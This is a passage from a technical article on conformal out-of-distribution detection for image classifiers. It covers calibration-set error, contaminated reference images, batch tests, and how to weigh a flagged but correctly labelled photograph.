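Conformal p-values limit false alarms but not misses. An operator could replace the OOD score with a random number and still get valid p-values. A threshold of 0.05 would then flag 5% of images whether or not they came from the training distribution, so passing would not be evidence that an image came from it.

A recent detector shows the same gap between false alarms and misses. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) train a generative model that converts each image into an array of numbers. For members, these numbers should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The detector tests whether the numbers fit that distribution and whether they contain regular patterns, and flags the image if either result is extreme enough.

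With a model trained on CIFAR-10, this detector separated CIFAR-10 pictures from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.946, but from celebrity faces with only 0.671. The operator can set the false-alarm rate to 5% in both cases, because that rate depends only on members, but the detector is then likely to miss many more faces than house numbers. Bomatter and his co-authors note that a poorly fitted generative model should also cause more misses without raising the false-alarm rate. They add that nobody can limit misses without making assumptions about the OOD images.

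In the table's first column, an unflagged image has a 99.4% chance of being from the training distribution, but almost all of that confidence comes from the 99% prior. When half the stream is OOD, an unflagged image has a 39% chance of being OOD.

### One calibration set

The 5% false-alarm guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, but the operator has only one. If that set contains too few high-scoring members, the operator will set the threshold too low and flag more than 5% of new members for as long as they use that set.

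With n calibration images and a threshold of α on the p-value, the actual false-alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. This gives the following ranges for that rate.

| Calibration images | Target rate | Actual rate for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5% | 1.7% to 10% |
| 999 | 5% | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 999 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.7% |

The spread relative to the target is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), so stricter thresholds need more calibration images to keep the same relative spread. The cat's p-value is uncertain in the same way. For 95% of calibration sets of 999 images, between 0.6% and 2.0% of members would get a p-value of 0.012 or less.

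Bates and colleagues propose raising the p-values to allow for an unlucky calibration set. The operator chooses a level of assurance, such as 90%, and the adjusted p-values are then valid at every threshold at once for at least that share of calibration sets. One version of the adjustment raises the cat's p-value from 0.012 to about 0.020.

The adjustment makes outliers harder to detect. In the tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a similar adjustment lowered the share of outliers found from 68% to 61% for credit card transactions and from 18% to 6% for mammography records. The adjustment is most useful when an operator will rely on one calibration set for a long time and false alarms cause serious problems.

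Bomatter and colleagues also give a guarantee for a particular calibration set. Their detector needs extra care because it combines two tests. If the tests were independent and each flagged 5% of members, together they would flag 9.75%. The researchers therefore split the calibration set in half. They use one half to put the two test results on a common scale and the other to set the threshold for the combined score. With n calibration images in total, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the false-alarm rate is at most

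α + 4√(log(4/δ)/n) + √(log(2/δ)/n)

With a target α of 5%, a δ of 5% and the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images reserved for validation, this limit is 19.6%. Lowering it to 6% would take about a million images.

The detector performs much better than this limit suggests. On new CIFAR-10 pictures, its false-alarm rate was close to the target across the range of thresholds. This is because, once the first half of the calibration set has fixed the scale, the combined score is an ordinary OOD score, and the operator ranks new images against the other 2,500 calibration images. Ignoring ties, the false-alarm rate therefore follows a Beta distribution and is between about 4.2% and 5.9% for 95% of calibration sets.

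### Contaminated reference images

So far, every calibration image has been a member. In practice, a colleague might have contaminated the calibration set by copying some of the clinic's photographs into the folder of held-out images from the photo-sharing site. Drawings that the collection script picked up from the site are members, so they are not contamination.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that contamination usually lowers the false-alarm rate and weakens detection. Suppose that 10 of the 11 calibration images that outscored the cat were not members. Without them, one image out of 989 would outscore it, and its p-value would fall from 0.012 to 2/990, or about 0.002, so the photograph would look more unusual.

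The effect depends on how high the contaminating images score. Bashari and colleagues proved that the false-alarm rate stays within the target if, on average, the share of contaminating images above the threshold is larger than the target rate. A reasonably accurate detector will normally meet this condition. If the contaminating images score lower than members, as house numbers did under the density model Glow, they can lower the threshold and cause too many false alarms.

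Deleting the highest-scoring reference images removes outliers, but also genuine members with high scores. The researchers compared this with having a person check the 50 highest-scoring images and remove only the true outliers. They used CIFAR-10 pictures as members and mixed in images from six other collections. The table gives the average false-alarm rates for a target of 1%.

| Contamination | No cleaning | Highest scores deleted | 50 highest checked | Gain in OOD images caught from checking |
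|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 52% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 79% |

When the researchers deleted the highest-scoring images, the false-alarm rate rose to as much as 3.6 times the target, even though they deleted the same share of images as they had mixed in. Checking 50 randomly chosen images and calibrating on only the members among them also failed. The smallest possible p-value with 50 images is 1/51, or about 0.02, so this method could never flag anything at a threshold of 0.01.

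Automatic cleaning may delete images of the unusual but genuine cats that the cat photograph should be compared with. If an operator removes the LaPerms from the calibration set because they score high, the next LaPerm will look even more like an outlier.

### Many images from one source

A batch of images may reveal a difference from the training distribution that is too small to detect in one image. Suppose the false-alarm rate is exactly 5%, and an operator receives 100 photographs from an unknown source, 12 of which have p-values of 0.05 or less. If the source produces such values 12% of the time, an image from it is only 2.4 times as likely to have one as an image from the training distribution. But 100 independent images from the training distribution would include 12 or more such values only about 0.4% of the time.

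This calculation works only if the photographs are drawn independently. A hundred pictures of the same odd-looking cat might all score high for the same reason, so they would provide little more information than one picture.

The calculation also does not account for error in the calibration set. If the actual false-alarm rate is 6.4%, the upper end of the range for 999 calibration images, 12 or more flags would occur in 2.7% of batches of members instead of 0.4%. The problem is worse in larger batches because all the test images share the same calibration set, so its error does not average out. Among 3,000 members, the operator would expect 150 flags but get about 192, 3.5 standard deviations too many.

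Fisher's combined test, a standard way to pool p-values, fails for this reason. For m images, it computes

F = −2 Σ log pᵢ

and concludes that the batch is not made up entirely of members if F exceeds a critical value of the chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. This critical value assumes independent p-values. Bates and colleagues show that any two conformal p-values from members have a correlation of 1/(n + 2) after the logarithm. This is tiny for each pair, but a large batch has so many pairs that the variance of F grows by a factor of about 1 + γ, where γ is the number of test images divided by the number of calibration images.

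With three test images for every calibration image and a nominal error rate of 5%, the test wrongly rejects 20.5% of all-member batches, again averaged over calibration sets. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the error is at least 71.7%. As the ratio of test images to calibration images grows, the average error approaches 50%. With 100 test images and 999 calibration images, the same formula gives an average error of only about 5.8%.

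The researchers' correction shrinks the excess of F over its expected value, 2m, before comparing it with the usual critical value:

2m + (F − 2m)/√(1 + γ)

When γ = 3, this halves the excess and, for large samples, restores the average error to 5%. It does not protect against an unlucky calibration set. To guard against one, the operator can divide by a larger number or apply Fisher's test to the adjusted p-values described above, but will then miss more foreign batches.

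Testing items in batches can improve detection considerably. Bates and colleagues grouped items into batches of ten, some of which were about half outliers. On a dataset of pen-stroke measurements, they identified 97% of the batches with outliers, compared with 42% of individual outliers in the earlier test. The batch test did better despite a stricter target for false discoveries (10% instead of 20%). A positive result means that a batch probably contains outliers, but it doesn't show which items they are.

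An operator may be willing to accept a source that supplies a few foreign images. In *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition*, Vejling, Pandey and colleagues (2025) test whether a source's share of outliers exceeds a chosen limit. One of their tests counts the p-values above a cutoff λ. A member's p-value exceeds λ with probability of about 1 − λ, while an outlier's should rarely do so. If λ = 0.12, about 35 of 40 members should have p-values above it. If only 26 of a source's 40 images do, a rough estimate of its share of outliers is 1 − 26/35, or 26%. The test then calculates how often a count that low would occur if the true share were at the limit and, as the worst case, no outlier's p-value exceeded λ.

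The researchers tried this on retinal photographs from two collections with the same disease labels. They had only 60 images for training and 40 for calibration, and received 40 images from each of ten sources with different shares of outliers. The test identified 91% of the sources that contained any outliers. With a limit of 10% outliers, it identified 81% of the sources above that limit, and with a limit of 20%, it identified 70%.

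The experiment resembles the problem of cat photographs from two sources, since it compares the same kind of picture from different origins. But the researchers cropped and shrank the images from one collection to match the other, which may have made the two collections easier to tell apart.

Vejling and colleagues define a source's outlier share as the part that cannot be explained as draws from the members' distribution. If 60% of the clinic's photographs could be explained that way, its outlier share would be 40%, even though all its photographs came from outside the training distribution.

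## What to do when the label is right and the OOD score is high

Someone has looked at the flagged photograph and agrees that it shows a cat. The classifier's confidence is 0.98 and the photograph's conformal p-value is 0.012. Four explanations are plausible:

- The photograph is an ordinary draw from the tail of the training distribution. It might combine a slightly odd pose with slightly dim light.
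- It belongs to a rare kind of member, such as the LaPerm, that the detector flags regularly.
- It shows a real cat but came from another source, such as the veterinary clinic.
- The detector is reacting to something that has no bearing on the origin, such as a date stamp.

Tail draws and images of rare kinds came from the training distribution, but a photograph from the clinic did not. If the detector is reacting to something irrelevant, the photograph may or may not have come from that distribution. The flag is then not evidence about the source, and the operator should return to their earlier estimate of the probability that the photograph came from the training distribution.

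The table shows the result each explanation would usually produce, with a threshold that flags 5% of members.

| Check | Tail draw | Rare kind of member | Another source | Irrelevant reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of origin | Training source | Training source | Other source | Either |
| Nearest training images | Ordinary cats, none very close | A few with the same unusual trait | Cats with a different camera, setting or processing | No clear pattern |
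| New crop or zoom | Score may fall | Score stays high | Score stays high | Score falls if the crop removes the cause |
| A different kind of detector | Often no flag | Often a flag | A flag if it can register the difference | Usually no flag |
| More images from the same source | About 5% flagged | About 5% flagged, many of the same kind | More than 5% flagged | Flags only on images that share the trait |

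### Records and nearest training images

A reliable record of an image's source is the only check that can establish on its own whether the image came from the training distribution. If the download log shows that the collection script fetched this copy from the photo-sharing site, the photograph came from that distribution, however high its OOD score.

Without a log, the operator can try a reverse image search. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, gave annotators this tool to identify what 2,597 disputed ImageNet pictures showed, partly because it can find an exact copy and its origin. If the search finds the cat photograph on the photo-sharing site, the site could have supplied it. But the clinic might hold the same file in a private archive, where a search engine would not find it.

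The next step is to look at the training images whose features are closest to the photograph's. If several of them show LaPerms, the operator can rank the photograph against held-out LaPerms instead of all members. Suppose 15 of 40 held-out LaPerms score at least as high as the photograph. The p-value within the breed is then 16/41, or 0.39, so the photograph's score is not unusual for a LaPerm. The operator should choose the comparison group before looking at its scores, since almost any picture will look ordinary in some group.

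A rare kind of image can produce far more than its share of false alarms. Rozumnyi and his co-authors found 655 pictures in ImageNet's own validation set that show nothing on the class list, such as a Denison barb (a fish) that ImageNet labels "electric ray". They treat these pictures as OOD, but the pictures are members by source, because the ImageNet project collected them with the rest. The researchers tested 21 detectors on each of eight networks, with thresholds set to flag 5% of the other validation images. The best detector for each network flagged between 19.8% and 35.6% of the 655 pictures, about four to seven times that rate.

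### Crops, edits and other detectors

Framing can matter a lot even when the prediction stays the same, as with the zoomed ostrich from the first section. Yang and colleagues report that its ranking dropped by 38.4 percentage points on ViM and 39.6 on ReAct, a detector that limits unusually large feature values before it computes the energy. The ReAct drop should be at most 38.6 points, because the zoomed picture still outranked 61.4% of the new-class images on that detector.

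Zooming by itself can raise an OOD score, so an operator who re-crops the cat photograph should crop the held-out members the same way before ranking it against them. If the p-value rises from 0.012 to 0.3, the original framing probably caused the flag. The flag can still be relevant, because if the clinic's staff usually photograph cats from very close up, tight framing is evidence that the photograph came from there.

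A more precise check is to change one suspected detail and leave the rest of the picture alone. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this check on photographs of skin lesions in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained classifiers on photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts, then measured how well 40 detectors picked out photographs that contained ink or charts. Most detectors did better when the ink or chart was similar in colour to the lesions, such as red, than when it was black or green. They then recoloured only the charts. Most detectors still did better with the lesion-like colours, so the colour itself was affecting the scores.

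An operator could paint over a date stamp in the cat photograph and compute the score again. Since editing can leave its own traces, it's worth also making an equally large edit elsewhere in the picture and comparing the scores.

A second detector helps most if its weaknesses differ from those of the original. Yang and colleagues looked at the pictures on which newer detectors disagreed most with the classifier's confidence. ViM tended to flag pictures that resembled textures, and ASH-B, which simplifies the features before computing the logits, tended to flag ones that resembled text. If ViM flags a cat on a patterned carpet and ASH-B does not, the carpet is a likely cause.

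Yang and his co-authors also ran detectors on five networks with random weights. Because these networks had never been trained, no picture should have scored as more familiar than another. The detectors performed at about chance on new classes, but they tended to give blurred pictures higher OOD scores than ordinary ones, and noisy pictures lower scores. Part of an OOD score can therefore come from the picture's properties and the network's architecture rather than from training. If the cat photograph is blurred and also scores high on an untrained copy of the network, the blur may explain the flag.

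The batch tests described in the previous section can be run if there are more pictures from the same uploader or folder and those pictures show different animals in different settings.

### The ImageNet-OOD experiments

How often detectors flag correctly labelled pictures from other sources is a question that Yang and colleagues tested on a larger scale in 2023. ImageNet-OOD, their collection of new classes, contains 31,807 images. These come from the same collection process as ImageNet, so they differ from it mainly in what they show. The researchers compared them with three collections that keep ImageNet's classes but change how the images look:

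- ImageNet-C contains ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur and other corruptions.
- ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches.

The tests covered nine detectors, including plain confidence, on 13 network architectures. All the networks were convolutional and trained on ImageNet, so the results may not hold for today's large pre-trained networks.

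On average, every detector gave higher OOD scores to sketches and renditions of familiar classes than to photographs of new classes. The gap was smallest for confidence. With sketches and renditions counted as familiar and new classes as OOD, the AUROC was 0.464 for confidence and 0.263 for the nearest-neighbour score. A high OOD score was therefore often caused by a change in appearance.

This sensitivity may also explain some of newer detectors' gains on earlier tests. ASH-B beat confidence by 5.5 percentage points of AUROC on OpenImage-O, a collection of new classes from a different source, but was 0.3 points worse on ImageNet-OOD. ViM led confidence by 4.3 points on OpenImage-O but had no lead on ImageNet-OOD.

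The researchers then set each detector's threshold to flag 75% of ImageNet-OOD and measured what fraction of correctly classified images from other collections it would also flag. They published these figures for seven of the detectors. The last column is the rate for ImageNet divided by the rate for ImageNet-R, which is the likelihood ratio of a flag when the label is known to be right.

| Detector | Correct ImageNet images discarded | Correct ImageNet-C images discarded | Correct ImageNet-R images discarded | Ratio, ImageNet to ImageNet-R |
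|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% | 0.43 |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% | 0.30 |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% | 0.32 |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% | 0.74 |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% | 0.32 |
| Nearest neighbour | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% | 0.70 |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 0.40 |

Yang and colleagues regard these discards as a drawback, since each one throws away a correct label, but they are useful to someone asking where an image came from. If the only alternative to ImageNet were a collection like ImageNet-R, a flag from ViM would lower the probability that a correctly classified image came from ImageNet from 90% to 74%. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores discard the most images from ImageNet-R, but their flags are the weakest evidence because they also discard more than half of the correctly classified ImageNet images.

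An ordinary photograph from another website looks much more like ImageNet's images than a tattoo or a toy does, so its ratio would probably be closer to 1. Part of the difference may also come from the choice of classes, since ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000.

### Combining confidence with the OOD score

To combine high confidence with a flag, the operator has to measure how often the two occur together among members and among OOD images. Multiplying their separate likelihood ratios would be correct if the two results were independent within each group, but the confidence and the OOD score usually come from the same network, and often from the same feature vector.

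The next table uses invented shares. As in the previous section, the detector flags 5% of members and 40% of OOD images.

| Result | Share of members | Share of OOD images | Likelihood ratio | From a 90% prior | From a 99% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, not flagged | 82% | 35% | 2.34 | 95% | 99.6% |
| Confident and flagged | 3% | 25% | 0.12 | 52% | 92% |
| Not confident, not flagged | 13% | 25% | 0.52 | 82% | 98% |
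| Not confident, flagged | 2% | 15% | 0.13 | 55% | 93% |

The cat photograph has a confident classification and a high OOD score. This combination occurs in 3% of images from the training distribution and 25% of OOD images, a likelihood ratio of 0.12. It lowers the probability that the photograph came from the training distribution from 90% to about 52%, or from 99% to about 92%, depending on the prior.

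Multiplying the separate ratios for confidence and the flag would give the wrong answer. Overall, 85% of members and 60% of OOD images are classified confidently, so high confidence alone has a ratio of 1.42. A flag alone has a ratio of 5/40, or 0.125. The product is 0.18, which would lower a 90% prior to 61%. This is wrong because, among flagged images, confident classifications are about equally common for members (60%) and OOD images (62.5%).

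Experiments also show that two scores from one network can contain overlapping information. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) studied feature scores for a related task, separating correct labels from wrong ones. Comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all training images improved a feature score's AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the score was used on its own. Combining the score with confidence reduced that gain to about 0.2 points, because confidence already reflected most of the same information.

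Within a predicted class, higher confidence can be evidence that an image came from outside the training distribution. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of tests with medical images, includes a classifier of surgical instruments. Among the images it labelled "Grasper", mean confidence was 79% for images from the training distribution and 94% for images from another collection. The classifier apparently tended to assign this label to instruments that fitted no other class. An operator with enough data should therefore build the joint table from images with the same predicted label as the image in question, in this case "cat".

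The cell that matters most may contain few images. If the operator tests 1,000 members and 1,000 OOD images and finds 30 and 250 in the "confident and flagged" row, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is about 0.08 to 0.17. With a 90% prior, the probability of membership could be about 43% to 61%.

The OOD column also requires images from a plausible alternative source. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem tried to lower a classifier's confidence on unfamiliar images by raising the softmax temperature as a novelty score increased. When they tuned the method on images from the training source, the best setting was usually to ignore the novelty score. In recognising gender from faces, the method did help when the tuning data included unfamiliar age groups. Images from the training source alone were therefore not enough to determine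 how much weight to give the novelty score.

### What a person's confirmation adds

If a person confirms that the photograph shows a cat, it does not belong to a new class. It could still come from a new source, since classifiers often label such images correctly.

Li and Hoiem trained a network to tell cats from dogs using 9 cat breeds and 20 dog breeds, then tested it on new images of those breeds and on images of 3 other cat breeds and 5 other dog breeds. It mislabelled 1.6% of the new images of familiar breeds and 9.5% of the images of unfamiliar ones. A correct label is therefore only 1.09 times as likely for a familiar breed as for an unfamiliar one (98.4% against 90.5%).

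How much confirming the label raises the probability of membership depends on what the OOD images show. In the joint table, suppose that 2.9 of the 3 percentage points for members are correctly labelled. If 15 of the 25 points for OOD images are images of new classes and the other 10 are correctly labelled, confirming the label raises the ratio from 0.12 to 2.9/10, or 0.29, and the probability of membership from 52% to 72%. But if the OOD images are nearly all cats from the clinic, and 24 of the 25 points are correctly labelled, the ratio stays at 0.12 and the probability at 52%.

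People also misjudge which class an image shows, though seldom when it shows an ordinary cat. Earlier annotators had marked 474 of the disputed images as showing no ImageNet class, but Rozumnyi and colleagues found an object from an ImageNet class in 197 of them.

### Using the label and recording the source

The operator has to decide whether to use the label "cat" and, separately, whether to record the photograph as a member of the training distribution, for instance by adding it to the calibration set.

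The confirmed label is safe to use even if the photograph came from the clinic. An app that sorts pet pictures can still file it under "cat", because the photograph's origin doesn't change which animal it shows.

Recording the photograph as a member is a claim about its origin, and a 52% probability is too low to support it. A wrong claim would contaminate the calibration set. Leaving out every flagged photograph would also distort the set, as automatic cleaning does. The operator should determine the photograph's origin from the records where possible and otherwise mark it as unknown. With a 99% prior, the probability is still 92%. That may be enough for a rough count of incoming members, but about eight of every hundred such photographs added to the calibration set would be foreign.

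### Confidence as a detector of wrong labels

Usually nobody has checked the label, so the operator must decide from the scores whether to trust it. According to Yang and colleagues, studies by Jaeger, Guérin, Zhu and their respective co-authors, and by Averly and Chao, all found that newer OOD detectors were no better than confidence at spotting wrong labels. In Yang and colleagues' own tests, confidence had the highest average AUROC of the nine detectors in all five comparisons, which combined mislabelled images with images of new classes.

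A breakdown of the scores helps to explain this:

| Comparison | Confidence | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled members against new classes | 0.869 | 0.863 | 0.854 |
| Mislabelled members against new classes | 0.547 | 0.618 | 0.624 |
| Correctly labelled members against mislabelled members | 0.864 | 0.777 | 0.762 |

The maximum logit and the energy give higher rankings to members that the network has mislabelled. This helps separate members from new classes, since a mislabelled image is still a member, but it makes errors harder to catch.

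The more recent work by Shin and Kim largely supports the earlier finding, but suggests that a feature score can improve on confidence slightly if the two are combined. Their method first removes the main directions of variation from an image's features. It then measures the distance from what remains to the 100th-nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class. Finally, it converts both this distance and the confidence into percentiles among correctly classified images, written s_r and s_m, and computes

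w log s_m + (1 − w) log s_r

Shin and Kim choose the weight w to separate right from wrong labels on ordinary validation images. They can tune it without OOD images because the classifier also mislabels some images from the training distribution. They use the combined score only for ranking, and do not assume that the two scores are independent.

In tests of five networks, covering 385 combinations of network and shifted images, the combined score matched or improved on confidence's AUROC in 379. In the other six, it was lower by at most 0.0002. The gains were larger when confidence alone was less informative. Of two versions of the same architecture, the one with less informative confidence gained 0.42 percentage points and the other gained 0.08. The extra score may not be worth the trouble for an operator whose network already has informative confidence values.

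### Whether to reject correctly labelled images from elsewhere

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject an image for looking different from the training images if the classifier labels it correctly. Li and colleagues argue that when covariate shift is mild, many applications would do better to classify the image correctly than to flag it. A hospital would rather have a classifier that works on another hospital's scans than one that only reports that they are different. Li and colleagues also point out that developers design networks to give the same answer when an image changes in unimportant ways.

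Training a network to detect new classes can make it less accurate on covariate-shifted images, which show known classes with a changed appearance. Li and colleagues trained one network normally and another with outlier exposure, which teaches a network to be uncertain about a chosen set of images from outside the training distribution. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%.

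Anthony and colleagues argue for rejecting some correctly labelled images with high OOD scores in high-risk work. A change in appearance can hide or distort the details needed for a diagnosis without changing the list of possible diagnoses. The classifier may still be confident, and may be right by coincidence, but in their view nobody should rely on such an answer. In their skin-lesion tests, purple ink lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9.

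The two positions are closer than they appear, since one concerns mild shifts and the other concerns shifts that damage the evidence. The better policy depends on how often the classifier is right on the shifted images and how harmful its errors are. Suppose its accuracy falls from 90% to 70% when a photograph contains purple ink. Rejecting 100 photographs with purple ink avoids 30 wrong labels but gives up 70 correct ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong label is more than 2.3 times as harmful as sending a correctly labelled case to a doctor, and missing a cancer is easily that much worse. For a pet-photo app that is right on 98% of the clinic's pictures, rejection is worthwhile only if an error is more than 49 times as harmful as an unnecessary rejection.

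The OOD score is a poor substitute for measuring the classifier's accuracy on the clinic's pictures. Anthony and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.39) across ink colours between the loss of accuracy and how well the Mahalanobis distance detected the ink. Once a person has checked the cat photograph, it no longer matters whether the classifier labelled that picture correctly by luck. The operator should still have someone check the labels on a random sample of the clinic's other pictures before accepting the rest unchecked.
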